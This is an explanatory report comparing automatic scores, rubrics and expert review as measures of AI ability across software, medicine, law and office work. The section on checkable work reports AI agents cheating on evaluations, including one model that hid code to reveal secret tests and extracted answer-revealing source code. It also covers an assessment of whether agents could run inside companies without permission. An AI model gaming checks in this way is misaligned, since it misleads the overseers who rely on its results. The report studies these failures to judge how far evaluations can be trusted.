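Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Occupation scores from the three models correlated at about 0.97, and scores for individual tasks at 0.87 to 0.90. This agreement is reassuring because an earlier comparison they cite, by Yin and colleagues, found that three models applying the 2024 index's rules agreed on only 57–73% of task labels, with average exposure ranging from 0.14 to 0.51.

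But some of the agreement between the indices may only reflect agreement between models, since models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake. The 2024 index gives some reason to suspect this. Both GPT-4 and people rated its tasks, and among digital tasks the newer index has a correlation of 0.379 with GPT-4's ratings and −0.102 with the human ratings. The two sets of ratings can also differ widely for a single job. GPT-4 rated medical transcriptionists' exposure at 0.87, while people rated it at 0.23. These differences don't show that the human ratings were right.

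The ratings also depend on the instructions, which tell the rater to count methods that could plausibly arrive within five years. They describe subjective tasks as trainable if someone can break them into verifiable criteria, which is the idea behind training with rubrics. A rater following these instructions will rate tasks that need professional judgement as more trainable than a sceptic would, so the index isn't independent evidence that rubrics work.

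Job descriptions leave out details nobody thought to write down. The laser builders whom Collins interviewed did not mention the short wire, and a task statement for their job would not have mentioned it either. A rater has to fill such gaps from the job title, which can lead to errors. One of Schaal's three models, a smaller one, rated a variety of jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other two did. A rater may also replace a broad duty with something easier to picture. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* lists retrieval and summarisation as common proxies for "analysis", which it defines as synthesising evidence into a supported finding. A model that treats "analyse" as "summarise" will overrate how easily it could learn the task.

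The share of work counted as "exposed" to AI also depends on whether tasks are weighted by employment or by pay. Bouquet (2026) found that a small fraction of tasks accounts for a disproportionate share of both. He estimates that software built on language models could help with tasks that make up 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment.

Nobody has yet validated the training index against what AI has automated, which Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as a next step. They mention signs that job openings have recently fallen in higher-scoring occupations relative to others, but employers cut openings for many reasons, so this doesn't show that AI is doing the work. A better test would be to fix the ratings now and check whether AI improves faster at the high-rated tasks over the next few years. This would be hard to do for the low-rated tasks, because someone would first need a way to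 tell whether AI had got better at them.

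## Automatic scores compared with expert review of AI work

Experts can judge work that no automatic test covers by reviewing it as they would a colleague's. Several research groups have therefore scored the same AI output both with a test or rubric and with expert reviewers. When reviewers reject work that scored well, their reasons show what the score left out. The evidence is best in software, where tests are easy to run and experienced developers already accept or reject proposed changes every day.

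### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, the agent's code passed every test the original programmer had written for the task. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions in full, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

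| Problem found in review | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a fairly good sign that the code worked, but not that the agent had documented it or written new tests for it. A sample of four solutions is far too small to give precise percentages. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, on tasks that took the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours.

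METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes to address 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that takes real issues from software projects and scores each solution by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

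Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years earlier, without saying who had written what. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it.

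The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. That may not be quite right, because the human changes had already been reviewed once and a maintainer might have recognised some of them. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness over final details is unlikely to explain the gap.

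Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. All three occurred among changes that had passed the tests, so the tests missed some plain errors as well as bad style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing solutions that did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more solutions whose only fault was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

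Headline estimates of AI ability depend heavily on the choice of judge. One common measure is the time horizon, defined here as how long a task would take a human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the judges.

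Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects may be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. METR saw little of this when it had maintainers review some solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests. Only one of the problems had a valid solution among those reviewed.

### Writing a maintainer's standards into a rubric

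Maintainers who know why they reject code can try to write the reasons down. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, paid for an unusually thorough attempt. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each task has a weighted rubric in which some criteria are blockers, requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

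One task is to make a single function print all of a program's warnings. The table lists what a maintainer might care about in such a change and how the benchmark handles each concern.

| What a maintainer might care about | How FrontierCode handles it |
|---|---|
| Warnings appear where they should, whatever the user's settings | Runs tests |
| The project still builds and follows its formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
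| The new tests would have caught the old problem | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change leaves unrelated code alone | Limits which files may change, and by how much |
| Warnings of several lines go entirely through the new function | Makes this a blocker |
| The project needed this change more than some other one | Does not score it |
| The contributor responds sensibly to criticism | Does not score it |

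Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly mishandled the multi-line warnings. It sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. Users would see no difference, because both methods currently print to the screen. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. A maintainer notices this by imagining what the next programmer might do, while an ordinary test of today's behaviour would not catch it.

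Some of the judgement can be written down, but doing so takes a lot of expert time. At 40 hours per task, the set represents at least 6,000 hours of work, and a criterion written for one task, such as the one about multi-line warnings, is of no use in grading the next. The last two rows of the table are harder to address with written criteria, because the maintainer has already decided that the task is worth doing and the benchmark grades the submitted code without any discussion.

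Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and less complete instructions than the previous version. It also adds more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon, which had been about seven points behind the leader, fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. These scores somewhat understate how often a model's code was acceptable, since a solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. Cognition also has a commercial interest in showing that software engineering is not yet solved.

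### How AI code holds up later

Maintainers care about code quality mostly because somebody will have to change the code later. Researchers can directly test whether AI-written code is harder to change than human-written code by giving an agent the same follow-up task on both.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of working functions and had AI agents restore them. They kept only the restorations that passed the existing tests, then gave the agent a further task on either its own version or the human original. Agents did worse on their own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The usual numerical measures of maintainability, such as how many paths run through a function, mostly did not explain the gap, and small differences in how the code checked its inputs and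 handled errors explained it better.

A second experiment traces the trouble to code that did not work correctly. For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier code. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, but two-thirds of that code already failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. When their code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the agents did about as well as from the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

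The two results look inconsistent, since Patel and colleagues also required the inherited code to pass its tests. Their tests may have missed changes in behaviour, which would fit their findings on input checks and error handling. If so, the difficulties in both experiments come mostly from code that behaves wrongly in ways nobody tested, and less from code that is ugly or hard to follow. The projects in the second experiment were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, and three tasks may be too few for poor design to cause much difficulty in a project of that size.

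*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI agents that real projects had accepted, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. This difference is modest. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. The changes that later needed fixing looked nearly the same as the others when maintainers accepted them. Expert review is more reliable than the tests, but it also misses problems.

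There is no agreed measure of whether AI code lasts as long as human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For the more autonomous Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed its code staying unchanged for less time than human code when every line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Survival is also not the same as quality, since a line may last for years only because nobody uses it.

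### Health advice

The best-known rubric test in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria and gave each one a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes harmful or misleading content. The test then uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check whether a reply meets each criterion.

OpenAI compared this grader with physicians on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Their agreement had a macro F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. The grader matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of the seven areas tested. This is reassuring about the grader, but it also means that physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a written criterion. The comparison did not cover the other criteria, most of which apply to a single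 conversation.

Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored well below the models. Physicians don't normally answer patients in long, complete messages, and a rubric with a dozen criteria favours replies that mention everything. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they practise medicine.

Suppose a patient writes that their stomach has hurt since yesterday. A rubric can give credit for a reply that asks where the pain is and advises urgent care if it moves to the lower right. A doctor seeing the patient in person would press on the abdomen and watch for a flinch, perhaps repeat the exam a few hours later, and eventually learn whether the appendix was inflamed. HealthBench gives credit for asking good questions, but it scores only the model's last reply, so no patient answers them. OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' requests, such as drafting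 notes and discussing a case, but it also grades written replies.

In a randomised study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or did not act on a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting details from users, but a test that supplies the full description can't measure that skill.

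### Legal drafting and advice

When legal work is scored with rubrics, whether AI products or lawyers score higher depends on the task. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared several legal AI products with lawyers in February 2025. The best products did better than the lawyers on most tasks, including answering questions about a document, but the lawyers were better at redlining, or marking up a contract with proposed changes. In a second comparison that October, the AI products scored 74–78% on about 200 legal research questions, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%.

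Scores were lower on harder tasks. Scale AI's PRBench, from November 2025, contains 1,100 law and finance tasks, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. The best model at the time scored 37% on the hardest legal tasks.

A weighted score can hide a fatal fault. A brief might make nine of ten expected points and lose only a few marks for citing a case that does not exist, but judges have fined lawyers for filing such briefs. In a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students, blinded graders found that students who used OpenAI's o1-preview wrote better legal analysis than students working alone, but their work also contained more invented material. FrontierCode's blockers would be one way to handle such faults.

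Redlining a contract seems to require judgment that the research questions don't test. A lawyer deciding whether to insist on a limit to the client's liability has to consider how badly the client needs the deal and how the other side is likely to react. A rubric can check that the lawyer raised the issue, but if it also specified how hard to push, it would only record what its author would have done.

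### Finished work from many professions

In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, experts compare finished work without starting from a list of criteria. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Others in the same occupation compared an AI's product with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

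OpenAI also built an automatic grader for these comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader is nearly as good as an additional expert, but neither is very reliable when judging a single piece of work.

Scores are far lower for complete freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients had paid for, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. People judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

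Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, and they appeared within about a month of each other, but the best AI came close to parity in one and scored near zero on the freelance projects in the other. The freelance projects are longer, and many require video or three-dimensional models, which AI systems handled badly at the time. A claim that AI "matches experts" therefore depends heavily on which work the testers chose.

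Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that developers pick tidy tasks with a clear end because they want tests they can run quickly and often, and that AI does much worse on the messier work around those tasks. Epoch AI points out that AI had already matched experts on GDPval while its effect on the economy was still limited. That is weak evidence by itself, since companies can be slow to adopt a tool that works well. The freelance index addresses part of Epoch AI's objection by not using automatic grading. But the AI still receives a finished brief and the necessary files, and getting a clear brief from a client can be a large part of a designer's job.

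Epoch AI proposed that people try AI on their own work and judge whether they would use the result. One of its researchers tried this in February 2026 with three tasks: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article onto two websites. AI failed all three. The rebuilt model looked convincing but gave wrong predictions, and the agent that moved the article made up the article's footnotes.

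Epoch AI has since turned this into a larger test, with tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors named in the title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that meets 65% of a rubric may have done less than 65% of the job, because the part it missed may include whatever makes the work usable. The test also covers only one small organisation with its own tastes.

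### Whether the reviewers are being fair

Reviewers may reject AI work out of habit. Some of their standards may also matter less when AI does the programming. METR raised that possibility in 2025, noting that AI systems have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than people, but thought it somewhat unlikely because good documentation and tidy code seem generally useful as projects grow. Large, long-lived projects also need stricter standards than one person's hobby program. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 changes by hand, found that these decisions reflect how each project works as well as the agent's ability.

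Habit probably explains some rejections. Two findings support this. Maintainers rejected about a third of human changes that had once been good enough, and Pan and colleagues found that agents could build on their own code once it passed every earlier test. But habit can't explain the rejection of solutions that did not fix the problem or broke something else. And some choices that look like matters of style, such as the split warnings, protect against a specific future mistake.

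Reviewers may also expect things that nobody told the AI, such as unwritten rules that a new employee would miss too. OpenAI notes that people wrote open-source problem descriptions for use in long conversations between colleagues, and METR stresses that its models had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise after feedback. METR's gap therefore reflects unaided first attempts, and the models may do much better with a little help.

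Missing context is a weaker explanation for an AI's failures when the information was available. METR checked that all 18 tasks in its 2025 study were solvable from public material, and Cognition's thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. The Epoch AI researcher also supplied context by giving Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new errors, and the researcher decided starting again would be easier. This test covered only one article, and the researcher who judged it had written the original.

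## AI results on tasks with and without quick checks

When maintainers reject AI-written code that passed its tests, they reveal a gap at one moment, but not whether it is closing. People who say that AI progress is concentrated on measurable work may mean only that AI systems are worse at hard-to-check tasks than at checkable ones, or also that they are improving more slowly at the hard-to-check ones. If only the first claim is true, AI will reach its present standard of coding in other work after a delay. If both are true, the delay will keep growing.

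Improvements in success rates are hard to compare across tasks. Suppose 60% of an AI's programs pass their tests one year and 80% the next, while experts accept 20% and then 40% of its research plans. Both rates rose by 20 points. The plans seem to have improved faster if we compare success rates, which doubled for plans and rose by a third for programs, but the programs seem to have improved faster if we compare failure rates, which halved for programs and fell by a quarter for plans. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, because no known scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

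### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the best-known attempt at a common scale. METR measures it in human working time, not in how long the model takes.

1. People with the relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
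3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀T))

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time, and α and β are the numbers that best fit the results. Take an invented model with α = 4 and β = −2, and measure T in minutes. It succeeds on 88% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 12% of 1,000-minute tasks, so its horizon is 100 minutes. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time would have to keep to tasks of about 20 minutes.

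In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

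The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 set that were meant to take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

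The same proportional increase in task length can also require different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two kinds of work could have the same doubling time only because, in one of them, AI was passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

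### Work that a program can check

METR got its fullest look inside AI companies in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mainly assesses whether AI agents could start running inside these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

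The evidence included the agents' ability at long software tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary, puts their time horizon at more than two days, about as high as METR's tasks could measure. It also reports that 16% of their successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If agents had appeared to succeed on half of those tasks, removing the cheating would leave a success rate of 42%. That would still be a strong result, but it would overstate the agents' ability if some cheating went unnoticed. The companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice and remove confidential details, so the published evidence probably makes them look somewhat better than the full record would.

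Cheating can make measurements unreliable. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. But METR had chosen these tasks partly because a program could check them, so some of AI's apparent lead on checkable work comes from weak checks.

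Mathematics has checks that are much harder to fool. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and several of the proofs came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted, no matter how long the proof took to find or how strange its central idea is. Machine-checked mathematics is therefore the extreme case of checkable work, and here AI has gone beyond what the best human experts had managed.

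These proofs weaken the explanation that AI fails elsewhere because it cannot do deep or original work. They provide much less evidence about whether AI can choose what to work on, because mathematicians had identified the famous problems as important long before any AI attempted them. Lean checks only that a proof is valid for the statement it is given, so someone also has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem.

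Large programming projects show a weaker form of the same pattern. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes agents building a web browser and a C compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the tasks the agents' measured horizons suggested they could handle. The results had flaws, and the projects were unusually well specified. A C compiler has a published standard, and a developer can test it on thousands of existing programs.

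Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems and scores the results automatically. Ease of checking may therefore not fully explain where progress speeds up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on models working without outside tools, as they do in this test. If so, an automatic check makes rapid progress possible, but developers still have to train for the task. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

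### Work that somebody has to judge

METR's November update included tasks whose results a program could not score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, which is close to METR's own daily work, and METR's researchers judged the designs. A good design has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and be practical to run, and a researcher may not know whether a design meets these requirements until several models have tried it.

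The staff found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design just above the bar still needed too much repair for METR to adopt. Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal explains exactly where the bar was.

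The result fairly clearly supports the level claim, since models that could finish a week of software work had not designed one evaluation that METR wanted to use. It points against the rate claim, because moving from clearly below the bar to slightly above it within a year is real progress, even though the models produced no useful designs in either year.

A second task asked models to judge philosophical arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built it on the idea that people who cannot agree whether a theory is right may still agree whether an objection to it is any good. One of their examples claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts:

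1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three experts scored the objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critique is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, since Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs can be true only if people ought to do what she thinks they ought to. The experts scored this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, mistakenly rated the strength of the first critique at 0.9.

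The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts do not agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would score below 100. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 85, based on roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. In METR's update, the models still did worse than people.

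The score relies on an answer key made from expert agreement, so it has the same weakness as a script concordance test in medicine. In the original version, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model did well largely by agreeing with one person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could do well by noticing style, because the AI-written critiques were mostly weak and the team's own long ones were almost always strong. However, the scores may understate what models can do, because *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple additional training brought out more of their ability to evaluate such arguments.

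Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability also judged the arguments better, which suggests that this skill improves as general ability does. But letting a model reason at length before answering typically did not help. Longer reasoning had been a main source of recent gains in mathematics and coding, so those gains may not have carried over fully to judging philosophical arguments. Both findings come from 2025 models, and newer ones may reason about philosophy more usefully.

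METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. This was only one task, but such choices are a large part of what people mean by research taste.

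### A study of ordinary office work

The best evidence for broader progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI work on over 3,000 tasks from O\*NET. They first used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote realistic examples of each task and had five models, from a pool of more than 40, attempt each example.

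People with experience in the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A 1 meant the work had to be redone from scratch, a 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Answers rated 7 or higher count as successes in the main results.

On tasks that take people three or four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, though they call this a fast scenario. Success rates depend heavily on the quality standard. On the researchers' fitted curves, if 60% of answers to a task are at least good enough, about 49% are of average quality or better and 26% are of superior quality.

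Task length mattered surprisingly little. Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate to about 52%. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in which AI improves at short and long tasks together. They interpret METR's results as a "crashing wave", in which AI goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at tasks of one length, and then does the same at longer ones.

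The study also found that AI's time horizon doubled every 3.8 months, very close to METR's 3.6. AI can still be improving at different rates on ordinary office work and checkable software tasks, because doubling the horizon raises success rates less on a flatter curve. The MIT curve has β = −0.31, so doubling the horizon raises the log-odds of success by 0.31 × log₁₀2, or about 0.09. For a task that AI completes half the time, this adds about 2 percentage points. On the steeper curve of the invented model, with β = −2, it adds about 15 points.

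AI is also improving on both short and long tasks, but a task's length is separate from how easily people can check the work. Mertens and colleagues did not sort tasks by how hard they were to check, but they did compare types of job. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 47%, and the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 73%. That order is consistent with the claim that AI performs at a lower level on work that is harder to check, but the gap is much narrower than the one between a machine-checked proof and an unusable evaluation design.

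The ratings may overstate AI's performance most on tasks where the work is hardest to check. An experienced paralegal can tell from a memo recommending a settlement whether it is clear, complete and professional, but not whether the client would have won at trial, so bad advice in a well-written memo may get a 7. The initial screening also left out tasks for which GPT-4 predicted little benefit from AI. The study is good evidence that AI is useful well beyond coding and mathematics, but weaker evidence that its judgement has improved to match.

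### Progress that has not shown yet

AI may be improving steadily at hard-to-check work without producing anything people would use. Suppose a research plan is useful only if the AI gets ten separate things right, such as asking a question nobody has answered, choosing a fair comparison and collecting enough data. If the ten are independent and equally difficult, the chance of a useful plan rises like this:

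| Chance of getting each part right | Average number of parts right | Chance that the whole plan is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A researcher who checked only whether each plan was usable would see almost no change as the AI improved from 50% to 70%, and would then be surprised by how fast it became useful. Counting the parts would have let the researcher predict this.

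Poor attempts can also make a task look harder to check than it is. If every plan is hopeless, reviewers have little reason to prefer one to another, and nearly every plan gets the same low mark on a list of criteria. The same criteria may separate the plans well once some are half right. On this view, some work that now seems impossible to score will become scorable as attempts improve, and developers will then be able to train on it.

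METR's evaluation-design task fits the argument that all-or-nothing standards can hide progress, since the models got closer to the bar but still produced no useful designs. But many software tests are also all or nothing, so the argument can't easily explain why results differ between tasks with and without quick checks unless hard-to-check tasks also have more parts or a higher bar. It also can't show that the hidden progress will continue, and an AI that stays at 70% on each part will rarely produce a useful plan.

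Counting parts requires someone to know what the parts are, which is reasonable for an experiment whose correct method is already known. But for the choice of a research problem, two good scientists might write different lists, and both lists might leave out the quality that made the choice good.

### Other differences between the tasks

Hard-to-check tasks tend to be longer, and AI does worse on long tasks of every kind, so some of the apparent effect of checking may be due to length. But length cannot explain the results on philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues report that people took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short argument and its critique. Models that finish week-long programming tasks were still worse than people at this. This is the cleanest evidence for the level claim, though it comes from one test with a small group of raters.

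Another possibility is that AI has had fewer examples to learn from. Very few people design AI evaluations, and most of their rejected drafts never become public. But philosophy and law have enormous written records, yet AI did relatively badly at judging philosophical arguments, and its lowest success rate in the MIT results was in legal work. Those records often lack a reliable verdict on which arguments or advice were good. A shortage of examples and a shortage of checks are therefore partly the same problem, and no existing comparison separates them.

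Noise is a bigger obstacle to the rate claim. Faisal notes that METR's update has few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Suppose reviewers reject all 20 of a model's designs. If the designs are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A later model with a true rate of 10% might have two of 20 designs accepted, or none. Reviewers also add uncertainty by judging inconsistently, which a program running thousands of software tests does not do.

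The rate claim has some support from outside these tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But real work is messier than a test in many ways besides being harder to check, so the slow growth could have several causes.

Researchers could measure the rate of improvement much better by keeping the outputs of older models. They could give models from several years the same short tasks, some with automatic checks and some without, and have the same reviewers grade all the unchecked work in one batch without knowing which model produced it. If reviewers grade each model when it comes out, their standards may rise as they get used to better work, which could hide a real improvement.

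## What AI companies' records show about delegated research

Researchers at AI companies give real tasks to AI agents all day, and the companies keep logs of what happened, which test designers don't have. These tasks weren't chosen because a program could score them, so the logs should cover more hard-to-check work than a benchmark does. But a person or an automated grader still has to decide which attempts succeeded.

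### How OpenAI counts a success

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI updated this method for its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

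| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

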